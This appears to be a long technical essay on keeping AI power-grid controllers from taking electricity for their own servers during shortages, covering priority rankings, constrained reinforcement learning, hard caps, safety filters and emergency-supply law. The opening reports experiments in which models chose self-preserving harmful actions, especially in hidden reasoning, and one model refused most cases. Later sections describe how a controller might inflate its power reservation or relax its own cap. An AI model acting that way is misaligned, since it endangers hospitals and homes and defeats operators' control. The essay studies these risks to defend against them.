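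GPT-5-Chat (2025) made the harmful choice in 0.9% of the visible thoughts and 92.7% of the hidden ones. This gap may not mean the model was lying, because a prompt that asks for a public thought and a secret one encourages a story about a deceptive machine. When Lu and colleagues asked three small models for a single choice instead, the models made the harmful one in 4% to 8% of cases, compared with 14% to 46% in their hidden thoughts. Lu and colleagues didn't report this comparison for GPT-5-Chat, so its rate for a single choice is unknown. They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to find out what a model really thinks.

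Low rates of harmful choices also need careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never made the harmful choice, but it refused to answer 67.9% of the cases. Although refusing is a sensible response to a strange question, it would not help in a control room during a shortage.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Lu and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt, saying that the mission matters most and that a model can no longer help anyone once it is shut down. The rate of harmful choices by Qwen3-8B (2025) rose from 8.2% to 46.4%, and the rates of the other two small models more than doubled. The added sentences are essentially Omohundro's argument for self-protection. An engineer might write something similar with good intentions, to stress that the town depends on the controller.

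### How well the results carry over to a controller

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, developed a method for judging such experiments and applied it to 19 studies. They graded whether each test measures what it claims to, how much of the behaviour it covers and whether its results would hold in real use. They rated self-preservation in AI systems "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. The rating rests on two studies that used artificial crises and strongly suggested goals to the models. Neither study tested whether a model would acquire resources.

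Under stricter grading standards, the rating falls to "speculative". Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, so they think striking positive results are probably over-represented. Their search ended in August 2025, and they did not grade DECIDE-SIM, ConflictBench, SurvivalBench or the Sugarscape study.

Their criteria are still useful for judging these experiments. DECIDE-SIM's prompt tells the model to keep itself running, so it is a poor measure of a survival instinct. It is a much better measure of whether a model with that instruction will break an explicit rule that protects hospitals, which is more useful for utilities to know because they write their controllers' instructions and can change them.

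A larger problem is that none of the experiments tests a controller that divides a supply between its own load and others. DECIDE-SIM's agents take power for themselves but do not run the grid, while the resource cases in ConflictBench involve allocating power but leave out the system's own supply. The experiments also do not test how much a model would take for another machine with the same needs. If Gemini 2.0 Flash would drain the hospital grid just as readily for someone else's computer, the fault is that it gives too little weight to hospitals, and a remedy aimed at self-preservation would not address the cause.

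I am not confident that any of the percentages would hold in real use. In these tests a model reads a description of a crisis and picks from a list of actions, whereas a real controller would also have live readings, a solver and perhaps an operator who could overrule it. The newest models in the four experiments date from 2025, so the results may also not apply to current models. The results are evidence that these failures can occur, but I wouldn't use them to estimate how often a model that a utility installs now would take too much.

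Uuk and colleagues suggest that realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours may be impossible to run responsibly. This is less of a problem when testing how a controller shares out electricity. Engineers can connect the actual control software to a grid simulator, replay an old storm and record how many megawatts go to the computing site, without putting anyone at risk. The main difficulty would be that a model might behave differently when it detects a simulation, and GPT-4o's response to the word "game" is a reason to check for that.

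## Ranking loads, including the controller's own

Replaying a storm can show how many megawatts a controller sends to its own computing site, but people can't judge whether that is too much until they decide where the site ranks. Engineers can write that decision into an objective as points, as in the 5 MW example, or as the money that customers lose when their supply fails. They can also use *ranked priority*, an order in which no gain to a lower class of load justifies a loss to a higher one. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter that differs, regardless of the letters after it.

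Points produce a weighted sum. If load i receives xᵢ megawatts and earns wᵢ points per MWh, the solver maximises

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Any solver can handle a weighted sum of the loads served, and reinforcement learning normally needs a single number to maximise. The drawback is that weights let the solver trade one load for another. If the hospital earns 10 points per megawatt and the pumps earn 8, the solver will take a megawatt from the hospital whenever doing so gives the pumps more than 1.25 MW.

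### Putting a price on lost supply

The *value of lost load* is the money a customer loses for each MWh that fails to arrive. If cᵢ is that value and dᵢ is the load's demand, the controller minimises

c₁(d₁ − x₁) + c₂(d₂ − x₂) + … + cₙ(dₙ − xₙ)

Since demand is fixed in the example, this is the same weighted sum with prices as the weights. Unlike points, prices have the advantage that outsiders can check them. An economist can estimate what an hour without power costs a bakery, but research can't confirm that a hospital is worth 10 points.

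However, ranking loads by money can produce an order that the town would reject. Suppose, using invented figures, that a power cut costs homes $5,000 per MWh not supplied, while the other jobs at the computing site earn $8,000 per MWh. With 8 MW of supply, the solver serves the hospital, the pumps and the control function, then gives the remaining 1.9 MW to the computing jobs and leaves the homes without power. This happens even when the figures are entered correctly and the site is labelled correctly, because the computing jobs have a higher value per MWh than the homes.

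A single price also describes a data centre's loss poorly. *Gaussian Process-based Approach for Bilevel Optimization in the Power System* (2020) notes that the usual objectives for restoring power assume a customer's loss is proportional to the power it lacks. A data centre's loss also depends on how it uses the power it still has, so the paper calculates that loss with a separate optimisation of the site's operation. This makes the price harder for outsiders to check, because they need to know how the site could rearrange its work.

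### Solving a ranked problem

Ranked priority needs no exchange rates. Let fₖ(x) be the power that class k receives under allocation x, with class 1 the most important. The controller solves a series of problems:

v₁ = the maximum of f₁(x) over all feasible allocations

v₂ = the maximum of f₂(x) over the feasible allocations with f₁(x) ≥ v₁

v₃ = the maximum of f₃(x) over the feasible allocations with f₁(x) ≥ v₁ and f₂(x) ≥ v₂

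and so on down the list. On the damaged network with 5 MW, it goes like this:

1. Set aside 0.1 MW for the control function, which leaves 4.9 MW.
2. Maximise the hospital's supply. The result is 4 MW.
3. Hold the hospital at 4 MW and maximise the pumps' supply. The result is 0.9 MW.
4. Hold both and maximise the homes' supply, then the site's surplus. Both get nothing.

The same steps work at any depth of shortage.

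| Supply (MW) | Control function | Hospital | Pumps | Homes | Surplus own load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.9 |

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) reviews this method for self-driving cars, which may have to cross a lane marking to get past a broken-down vehicle but must not hit anything. The method's computing time depends heavily on the number of classes, because each one adds another problem to solve. This hardly matters with four loads, but on a large network with thousands of switches, a controller with seconds to act may not have time for a separate optimisation per class, so engineers often try to get the same result from a single weighted sum.

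### When weights give the same result

If loads can take any fraction of their demand, the town's points already reproduce the ranking. Each megawatt taken from a lower class adds exactly one megawatt to a higher one, so any descending weights would work, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 10, 8, 1 and 0.

Network limits can prevent this one-for-one exchange. After storm damage, for example, the pumps might have to give up 1.5 MW for the hospital to get one more megawatt. This change would gain 10 points and lose 12, so a controller maximising the weighted sum would not make it, although the ranking requires it. The hospital would need a weight of more than 12 points per megawatt.

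Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, prove that any linear problem has a set of weights that reproduces the ranking for every value of the constraints' right-hand sides. In the 5 MW example, the right-hand sides are the available supply and maximum demand, so engineers could choose the weights once and use them in both mild and severe shortages. But the weights depend on the coefficients in the constraints, such as the 1.5 above, and storm damage can change those coefficients. Real power flow is also nonlinear, although engineers often approximate it with linear equations.

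Outside such special cases, equivalent weights may not exist. Halder and colleagues list linearity, convexity and yes-or-no objectives among the assumptions that make them possible, and add that good weights for one scenario may be wrong for another.

Switches that cut off a whole load at once make the problem non-linear, but the town's points still preserve the ranking for a single hour. The hospital's 4 MW are worth 40 points, the pumps 16 and the homes 6. Each load is worth more than all those ranked below it combined, so dropping a higher-ranked load to serve lower ones never raises the score.

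A standard way of setting weights can fail this test. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes the usual choice as powers of a number B, so three classes get B², B and 1. The paper used B = 2, which was enough for the scheduling problems it solved within the time limit. In the town, B = 2 would give the hospital 4 points per MWh, the pumps 2 and the homes 1. With 10 MW left after the control function's share, the solver can add either the pumps or the homes to the hospital. It would pick the homes, which score 6 points against the pumps' 4. B would have to be above 3 for the solver to pick the pumps.

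Researchers who work on repair scheduling and power restoration set priority weights in different ways. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) puts completed repair time ahead of travel costs by calculating a large weight and adding 1 to make the order strict. *Coordinating Multiple Sources for Service Restoration to Enhance Resilience of Distribution Systems* (2018) sorts loads into levels and asks only that the weights be "sufficiently different", leaving the numbers to the user. A utility that chooses its own weights this way should test them against the actual sizes of the loads, because a large enough block of homes can outscore a hospital even when their weights look far apart.

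Very large weights can magnify rounding errors. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) constructs problems with n objectives in which the weights needed to select one particular efficient outcome differ by a factor of at least (n − 1)ⁿ⁻¹. This bound is 4 for three objectives and over 387 million for ten. Solvers accept tiny constraint violations as rounding error, and at a weight of 387 million, a violation of a millionth of a megawatt is worth 387 points. Rounding errors could therefore add more to the score than supplying the town would.

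### An hour at the hospital for seven hours at home

Repairs require the controller to compare one hour with another. Suppose crews can reconnect the homes seven hours sooner if the controller first cuts off the hospital for an hour, because the line must be dead while they work. Suppose also that there is enough power for everybody once the work is done. The hospital loses 4 MWh, or 40 points, and the homes gain 42 MWh, or 42 points. The plan therefore scores higher under the weighted sum, even though the same weights would protect the hospital in any single hour.

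To rule out such trades with the homes over a 24-hour outage, the hospital's weight would have to be above 36 points, because the homes can gain as much as 144 MWh. If the controller could cut the hospital's power for as little as five minutes, the weight would have to be above 432. The right weight therefore depends on the longest outage and the shortest cut, and engineers know neither for certain when they write the objective. Ranked priority rules out the plan without any such calculation, because the hospital's supply over the day falls by 4 MWh.

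The rejection may still be a mistake. A hospital with a working generator might lose nothing in that hour, while seven more hours in a freezing house can kill somebody. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) gives each load a criticality between 0 and 1 and lets that value change as an outage gets longer. A hospital could start with a moderate value and rise to the top when its generator runs low on fuel, and the value for homes could rise as they get colder. The people responsible for the network would have to write these rules in advance, since a controller that could change the ranking during a storm could also change it in its own favour.

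Engineers also need to specify the period over which the ranking applies. For example, cutting the hospital's power for one hour today might prevent a three-hour failure there tomorrow. A controller that applies the ranking to each hour separately will not make the cut, but one that applies it to total supply over the outage will, because the hospital loses two fewer hours of power overall. Ranking total supply is usually better for the hospital, but it relies on the controller's forecast.

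### The case against strict ranking

A strict ranking can impose large losses on lower classes for trivial gains in higher ones. Of the hospital's 4 MW, perhaps 1 MW runs the laundry, offices and car park. The ranked procedure supplies the whole hospital before the pumps, which then get 0.9 MW of the 2 MW they need. If engineers moved these three loads to a class below the pumps, the pumps would get 1.9 MW.

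All-or-nothing switches make the losses worse. In a larger town, the homes might form a single 50 MW block, with 52 MW available after the control function's share. A controller following the strict ranking would supply the hospital and the pumps, leaving 46 MW, which is too little for the block, so every home would go dark. A controller maximising the town's points would instead cut off the hospital and supply the pumps and homes, scoring 66 points rather than 56. An operator would try to split the block first, but if that were impossible and the hospital had a good generator, few people would want the ranked result.

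Uncertainty causes a similar problem. Suppose the town has a charged battery, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the hospital will need it tonight. If the ranking is applied to expected supply, saving the charge for the hospital outranks lighting the homes, and the battery stays full until morning. There is nearly always some action that would make a hospital very slightly safer, so a controller that applies a strict ranking to forecasts might never supply the homes.

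Rounding helps with this. Halder and colleagues round each objective to a limited number of levels, then pack the levels into one number, with the most important objective in the leading digits, so that an ordinary single-objective solver can handle the ranking. The rounding also means that two allocations count as equal for the hospital if they round to the same level, and the lower classes can then decide between them.

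Commercial software offers tolerances for the same purpose. The example in AIMMS's *Multi-Objective Optimization*, the manual for a modelling package, ranks distance ahead of travel time with a relative tolerance of 0.1, which lets the solver accept a distance up to 10% worse than the best. The same tolerance on the hospital's supply would cut it to 3.6 MW and raise the pumps' to 1.3 MW. The solver will use the whole tolerance whenever a lower class can benefit, so choosing this technical setting is also a decision about how much power the hospital gets. If every class had the same tolerance, some power would reach even the bottom of the list. The homes would get 0.13 MW, and about 13 kW of that would go on to the controller's surplus computing, even though the hospital, the pumps and the homes were all short.

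These objections are good reasons to define classes by function and to ignore negligible gains, but weaker reasons to return to a plain weighted sum. A weighted sum avoids the large losses only if someone has chosen the weights well.

### Sharing power within a class

Ranking classes of loads does not determine which loads within a class get power. According to AIMMS, the CPLEX solver blends objectives of equal priority using weights, so the difficulties with weights arise again within each class.

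RAND's warning about old, poorly insulated homes applies here. Suppose the homes are allocated 1.9 MW, and an old house needs 3 kW to stay warm while a well-insulated one needs 1 kW. The power could heat 1,900 insulated houses or about 630 old ones. A controller that maximises the number of warm homes would cut off the old houses first, even though its objective sounds humane. Ranking homes above offices would not prevent this, because both kinds of house are in the same class.

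The usual alternative is to take turns. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) compared a simple rota, which cuts off each zone for an hour in turn, with a schedule that minimises the total cost of the outages. The rota cost 465,640 units and the optimised schedule 360,210. The paper calls this a 29% reduction, but it is about 23% of the rota's cost. A town might reasonably accept the extra cost in return for equal treatment, particularly if the figures place a low value on a poor household's discomfort.

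### Priority lists in law

Existing rules mostly protect a short list of users and divide the cuts among everyone else. In the United States, NERC's emergency standard requires operators to plan load shedding that spares critical loads, but it does not rank users nationally. *When manual load shedding is necessary*, published by MRO, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, gives hospitals and first responders as examples of critical loads. It says operators can generally rotate cuts in a widespread shortage, though an extreme event may force them to shed a lot of load quickly.

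Utilities usually shed load by switching off local circuits, which misses customers connected directly to the high-voltage network. *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 Texas law, requires utilities to have a way of curtailing very large customers of this kind during involuntary load shedding. It applies to loads connected after 31 December 2025 and exempts critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities. Utility Dive reported that data centres would be among the users affected. According to a Texas Legislature analysis, the bill is meant to protect residential customers by making large loads share the burden, which is weaker protection than giving homes priority.

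The law also lets the grid operator direct a large customer with enough backup generation to use it or reduce consumption, once the operator has used up most of its market measures. Customers usually count as large at 75 MW. A 2 MW computing site would probably fall outside both rules. But if the control software ran in a large new data centre, a utility could cut off the essential load along with everything else in the building unless somebody had arranged otherwise.

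Britain's list is more detailed. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026) defines four tiers of protected sites, which stay connected during planned rotating cuts.

| Tier | Basis for protection | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the energy system running | Power stations, network operators' key facilities, gas compressors |
| 1 | Loss of power would soon endanger lives | Major hospitals |
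| 2 | Loss would seriously harm health, security or essential services | Drinking-water sites, ambulance control centres, data centres vital to essential services |
| 3 | Loss would cause severe damage or long delays in restarting | Glass, steel and paper plants |

The code's numbers mostly determine who qualifies and what evidence an applicant needs, rather than setting a strict ranking. If supply cannot cover even the protected sites, network operators may use their discretion, giving priority to preserving life and preventing disasters. The code also recognises that the electricity industry has to meet its own needs, especially for generating capacity and nuclear safety.

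The code divides unprotected customers into 18 blocks of nearly equal demand and cuts the blocks off in turn, normally for three hours at a time. After a brief shortage, the rota resumes in the next emergency where it stopped. National Grid's *Rota load disconnections* warns that households are not exempt, even if they are on the register of customers who need extra help. The hospital laundry problem therefore also occurs in reverse, because somebody who depends on medical equipment at home gets the same priority as the neighbours.

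These lists also take time to apply. Britain's industry-run version of the rota needs at least eight hours' warning. NESO, which operates the British transmission system, published a proposal to change the grid rules because operators had to disconnect between 20% and 40% of demand too quickly to use the code's blocks, and could not spare critical sites even where the equipment allowed it. A fast controller with a good ranking could spare more of them, which is probably the best argument for letting software choose which loads to cut.

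Water law also ranks uses. For example, South Africa's National Water Act of 1998 provides for a Reserve that takes precedence over the water the state allocates to other users. One part of the Reserve covers what people need for drinking, preparing food and personal hygiene, and the other protects aquatic ecosystems. Under this rule, a controller that cooled its surplus computers from a reservoir would have to compete with farms and factories for the remaining water, and could not hold back the town's drinking water to keep its own intake submerged.

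### Where the controller's own load belongs

The control function should get a small, fixed reservation, which operators can withdraw when they hand over to a fallback. It should not be in the top class of a strict ranking, because such a ranking doesn't limit how much power the top class can take. If "keep control running" were the first objective, the controller could take the pumps' 0.9 MW for backup servers, however small the risk those servers guarded against. With a fixed reservation, the controller gets only 0.1 MW, and the ranked procedure starts with the hospital.

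The surplus should rank with ordinary commercial load. The 5 MW example already ranks it below the homes, and in Britain it would be on the disconnection rota with shops and offices. There is no reason to keep the site's other jobs running when the same jobs in a building across the road would have lost power.

Britain's code already comes close to this arrangement. A network operator's control room would probably qualify for Tier 0, and a data centre that runs the control software might qualify for Tier 2. Either site must reduce its consumption, as far as is reasonably practicable, to what its protected function needs. Sites of national or regional significance can get an exemption if they cannot use less without losing their service.

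When switches can only connect homes in whole blocks, this scheme can supply the controller's surplus load while homes have no power. With 8 MW of supply, the control function, the hospital and the pumps use 6.1 MW, leaving 1.9 MW. If the homes are a single 6 MW block, that is too little to supply them, so a ranked solver would send it to the surplus load, which can use exactly that much. This is not self-serving under the definition, because the homes could not have used the power. With six blocks of 1 MW, however, one block would get power and the surplus load would get at most 0.9 MW. A controller or vendor that could decide how to group the homes would influence how much power reached its own site, so the utility should keep that decision.

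### Measuring the essential part

A reservation is only as accurate as the measurement it is based on. Every extra 0.1 MW claimed as essential load for the site takes 0.8 points an hour from the pumps, and a claim of 1 MW would leave them without power. The ranking would still look correct, because the controller would be taking only its approved share.

The vendor has a reason to claim too much, because a large reservation makes its product less likely to fail. The controller can also inflate the figure. Suppose the utility sets the reservation each month at the site's average consumption in the previous month. The controller could then raise the reservation for the next storm to 2 MW by running all the servers on calm days, when there is enough power for everyone. It could also spread the control work across every server, so that none of them can be switched off. An optimiser told to share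 computing work evenly might do this even if none of its objectives concerned electricity.

A trained policy could learn to inflate its reservation deliberately only if its simulator covered both the monthly review and the later storm, and few simulators would. For now, an inflated reservation seems more likely to come from a carelessly written measuring rule or an optimistic vendor than from deliberate inflation by the controller.

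The utility can avoid most of this by measuring how much power the control function needs instead of how much the whole site uses. Its engineers could replay a past storm on the control software and switch off servers one at a time until control got worse, reading the consumption from a meter that neither the vendor nor the controller can adjust. They would use a storm because it may bring more alarms and calculations than a calm day. They would have to repeat the test after major software updates. Britain's network operators check every two years that a protected site still qualifies, which suits a hospital but is too slow for software that may change every month.

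Some margin is sensible. Reserving 0.15 MW instead of 0.1 MW lowers the pumps' score by 0.4 points an hour. If the controller would otherwise fail and leave the job to a fallback that scores 40, the margin is worthwhile when control needs the extra power in more than about one hour in 18. A worse fallback would justify a larger margin, and the people responsible for the pumps should set it.

The site could also supply its essential load from its own battery or generator. Under Britain's code, most applicants for protection are asked to explain why they cannot install standby generation, though sites in Tiers 0 and 1 may be excused. Running the control function for 24 hours would take 2.4 MWh, and the network would not have to reserve any power for the controller while that supply lasted.

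## Limits on what the controller may take

A reservation of 0.1 MW helps the town's pumps only if something stops the controller from drawing more. Engineers can penalize the controller for each extra megawatt-hour, limit the harm it does on average, limit how often it does serious harm, or rule out any extra draw. Papers on reinforcement learning tend to call all four methods constraints, although they permit very different outcomes. In the table, C is the hospital's unserved demand and R is the total reward.

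| Type of limit | Formula | Example | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | maximise R − λC | Each missing MWh costs λ points | Any shortfall that gains more than λ points per MWh |
| Average limit | average of C ≤ d | 0.1 MWh per hour on average | A long outage, if enough other hours go well |
| Probability limit | probability that C > d is at most α | More than 0.4 MWh in at most 1% of storms | A total outage in that 1% |
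| Hard constraint | C ≤ d at every step | Never more than 0.1 MW short | Only shortfalls within the limit |

A *hard constraint* is a limit that no gain in the objective can buy off.

### What a penalty has to outbid

In the 24-hour example with the all-or-nothing site, staying on earns 720 points and uses 48 MWh, so a penalty of λ points per MWh of the controller's own draw reduces the total to 720 − 48λ. Handing over earns 48 points, so the penalty must exceed 14 points per MWh for handing over to score higher. If an engineer set the penalty at the hospital's 10 points, on the principle that nothing should outrank the hospital, the controller would earn 240 points for staying on, which is more than it would earn for handing over.

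The threshold also rises with the length of the emergency. For an emergency of T hours, it is 15 − 24/T, which gives 14.5 for two days and almost 14.9 for a week. A penalty of 15 is high enough for an emergency of any length, but it makes the controller hand over even if the fallback is broken, in which case the town loses 672 points a day.

The penalty needed rises steeply with the risk of failure. A penalty of 4.1 points per MWh on surplus load would stop the controller from running backup servers on the pumps' power to avoid a 1% risk of failure. If the risk were 10%, as it might be in a bad storm, the penalty would have to be about 113 points per MWh.

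Engineers usually find a workable penalty by trial and error. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, repeated an experiment in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a method that uses the limit directly can need only one. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability. If a vendor lowers a penalty coefficient from 15 to 13, the change looks like routine tuning, but anyone can see that raising a cap from 0.1 MW to 2 MW lets the controller take more power.

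### Limits on average harm

The standard model for an average limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost to the usual states, actions and rewards, and the policy must maximize reward while keeping its expected total cost within a fixed limit.

Suppose engineers limit the hospital's unserved demand to an average of 0.1 MWh per hour. Over forty hours, this allows a total shortfall of 4 MWh. The hospital needs 4 MWh an hour, so the controller may cut off its power completely for one hour. If the limit is averaged over a year, the controller may cut off power for 219 hours, or about nine days in a row.

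Rare emergencies have little effect on such an average. If the controller keeps drawing 2 MW throughout a 24-hour emergency, the hospital loses 24 MWh. With one such emergency a year, the loss averages less than 0.003 MWh per hour over the year, so the limit would not change the controller's behaviour. Averaging over the emergency alone is much stricter, but it still allows the hospital to go 36 minutes without any power.

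Average limits suit tasks such as storage and load scheduling, where brief deviations may be acceptable, but most limits on a grid have to hold at every instant, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024). *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that designers usually set the average limit above zero, which is incompatible with a limit that must hold in every state.

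### How training turns a limit into a price

The usual way to train a policy under an average limit is to attach a price to the harm and adjust the price as training proceeds. This price is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. Ramirez and colleagues give the basic rule:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

Here C is the harm in the latest round of training, d is the limit and η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when C is above d and falls when C is below it.

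The 24-hour controller shows how this can go wrong. Let λ be the penalty for each MWh the hospital lacks. Staying on leaves the hospital 1 MW short all day and scores 720 − 24λ, while handing over scores 48, so the controller hands over once λ passes 28. Suppose η = 2, the limit is 0.1 MWh per hour, and the policy always picks the option that scores higher at the current penalty. The penalty starts at zero and rises by 1.8 a round, reaching 28.8 after 16 rounds. The controller then hands over, the shortfall disappears, and the penalty drops by 0.2 a round until staying on scores higher again.

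From then on, the controller hands over in nine of every ten rounds and stays on in the tenth. The average shortfall is exactly 0.1 MWh per hour, as the limit requires, but in every tenth round the hospital lacks a quarter of its power all day. Engineers who stopped training in that tenth round would install the policy that stays on. A fixed penalty on the shortfall can't make the average shortfall equal the limit, because the controller always stays on when the penalty is below 28 and always hands over when it is above 28.

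Real training is more gradual but has the same tendency. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the Lagrange multiplier, which weights the penalty for breaking a limit, oscillates and overshoots, so that agents break their limits during training. They adjust the multiplier according to the size and trend of the current violation as well as past violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a further reduction in oscillation in simulation. According to Su and colleagues, this family of methods is the most widely used in power systems but cannot guarantee that a policy stays strictly within its limits.

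A limit of zero removes the loophole in theory, since an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. But if training still enforces the limit through a penalty, policies can break it, as they often did in RL2Grid.

### Limits on the probability of harm

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that harm exceeds a threshold. For example, it might allow the hospital to lose more than 0.4 MWh in at most 1% of storms. But it does not cap the loss in those storms, so the hospital could lose a full day's supply of 96 MWh in each of them.

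*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also lists a limit on the average excess over the threshold, which does depend on the size of the loss. Total outages in 1% of storms would add 0.956 MWh to that average, so a limit of 0.5 MWh would rule them out at that rate but still permit them in 0.5% of storms.

For some tasks, even a small probability of failure is too much. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a 99% success rate may not be good enough. Its method gives the policy a safety budget and lets it observe how much is left, so it can learn to be more careful as the budget shrinks. A hospital that is 1 MW short would use up a budget of 0.4 MWh in 24 minutes. In theory, any outcome that exhausts the budget is scored as infinitely bad. The software has to use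 a large finite number instead, which is again a penalty, though a very steep one.

Other researchers apply the limit at each step. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of the constrained model in which every transition must meet the limit. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) adds up the excess at each step, and steps below the limit don't reduce the total. Under the second paper's definition, an action is safe only if it meets the limit now and every state it might lead to also has a safe action available. However, the paper's method has to learn how much each action counts toward the limit, and it breaks the limit while learning. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on infrastructure that serves a town.

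### A cap on the controller's own load

The hard constraint that matters most for self-serving allocation is that while any critical load is short of power, the controller's own load may not exceed its essential part. If h, p and c are the megawatts that go to the hospital, the pumps and the computing site, this means:

if h < 4 or p < 2, then c ≤ 0.1

The cap protects the critical loads even when the objective is wrong. If somebody has given the whole site 12 points per MWh, the solver still cannot send it more than 0.1 MW of the 5 MW available, and the hospital and the pumps get their intended shares. With 8 MW, however, the cap no longer applies because both critical loads have all they need, and the solver sends the remaining 2 MW to the mislabelled site instead of to the homes. Engineers could extend the cap to cover homes, but some power might then go unused when the homes form a single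 block too large to connect.

People have to fix the essential part as a number. If it were defined as whatever the controller needs to keep running, the cap would have no effect in the 24-hour example, because the site can't run on less than 2 MW and all 2 MW would count as essential. With a fixed figure of 0.1 MW, the site has to shut down and hand over to the fallback, which helps the town only if the fallback works. A utility should therefore test the fallback before relying on the cap.

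Engineers also have to apply the cap to the proposed allocation, not to the last set of readings. Suppose supply is 7 MW and the last readings show no shortage. A cap based only on those readings would let the mislabelled site take 2 MW, leaving the pumps 1 MW short. At the next reading the cap would reduce the site's power and the pumps would recover, and the cycle would repeat every few minutes.

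If a broken line cuts off power to the pumps, the cap still holds the site to 0.1 MW, even though its surplus load takes no power from any critical load. The rule is therefore stricter than the definition of self-serving allocation. An exception for critical loads that power can't reach would permit the surplus load, but a controller that operates the switches could cut off the pumps itself and then qualify for the exception. The strict rule prevents this, and the computing time it wastes is a minor loss by comparison.

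### When the limits conflict

The hospital, the pumps and the control function together need 6.1 MW, but the damaged network can supply only 5 MW. If engineers write all three needs as hard constraints, an ordinary solver reports that no allocation satisfies them, and someone has to specify which constraints to relax.

When constraints conflict, the dispatch software in Australia's main electricity market breaks them in a predetermined order, which the Australian Energy Market Operator sets out in its *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024). The penalty for breaking a constraint is its factor, times the highest price the market allows, times the number of megawatts by which the software breaks it. Almost every factor is above 1, so the software uses all the available generation, however expensive, before it breaks a constraint. The limits on safe network operation have a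 factor of 360, which is higher than the factor for leaving demand unserved, so the software sheds load before it overloads the network.

These constraints are technically penalties, but they are so large that an ordinary gain can't outweigh them. They still have to be set carefully, because several smaller penalties can add up to more than a larger one. When AEMO orders a power station to run at a certain level for system security, the order may conflict with both a fixed output and a maximum output entered by the station's owner. Those two limits have penalty factors of 380 and 370, which total 750, so AEMO gives its own order a factor of 755.

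For the town, the cap on the controller's own load should rank first. There may not be enough power for the hospital and the pumps, but the controller can always meet the cap by drawing less power, or none. Similarly, AEMO applies its highest factor, 1,160, to limits that hold equipment at zero while it is out of service. The cap can conflict only with keeping the controller on, for instance if a storm raises the control function's needs to 0.15 MW, which is 0.05 MW above the cap. The people responsible for the network should decide beforehand whether the controller then hands over control or gets the extra power.

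If the controller decides which limit to relax first, it will choose the one its objective values least. A controller rewarded for staying on will relax the cap on what it may take, and operators trying to prevent a blackout have no time to debate the choice. A fixed order can still be wrong, so the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) may change the factors that set its order when they produce unreasonable results. For Western Australia's separate market, AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* says it must publish each urgent change with the reasons for it. Changes to a controller's cap should meet at least that standard, and the controller should not be able to make them.

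### Safety filters

A safety filter applies a limit while the controller is running, whatever the controller learned in training. Su and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A shield uses rules that engineers computed before training, while a safety layer moves the policy's proposed action into the safe region. Both need a good model of the network to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

In the 5 MW example, the controller might propose 2 MW for the site and 3 MW for the hospital. The filter detects that a critical load is short of power and cuts the site to 0.1 MW, which frees 1.9 MW. It needs the ranking as well as the cap to assign that power, with 1 MW going to the hospital and 0.9 MW to the pumps. A simpler filter would reject the proposal and leave every switch as it was. That would not help if the site was already running on 2 MW when the storm hit, so the default action should be to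 shed the site's surplus load.

Gitesh Malik tested a filter of this simpler kind on simulated grids in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. The filter simulates the next step for each proposed action and rejects any action that would overload a line. According to the appendix, the controller could only disconnect a line or do nothing, and the filter replaced every rejected action with doing nothing. Malik trained policies on a small grid and tested them there in normal operation and after a forced line outage. Malik then tested them on a larger grid without retraining. The two-level policies choose a broad goal first and leave its execution to a lower layer. A line loading of 1 means the line is at its limit.

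| Test | Controller | Steps survived (of 200) | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Plain policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | not given |
| | Plain policy with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| | Random actions with filter | 102.1 | 0.96 | not given |
| Small grid, line outage | Plain policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Plain policy with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
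| | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Plain policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Filter alone | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-level policy | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After an outage, the plain policy kept the small grid running roughly three times as long with the filter as without it. But the average peak loading was still 1.14, well over the limit the filter was supposed to enforce. This is probably because the outage itself overloaded a line, and a filter that responds by doing nothing leaves the overload in place.

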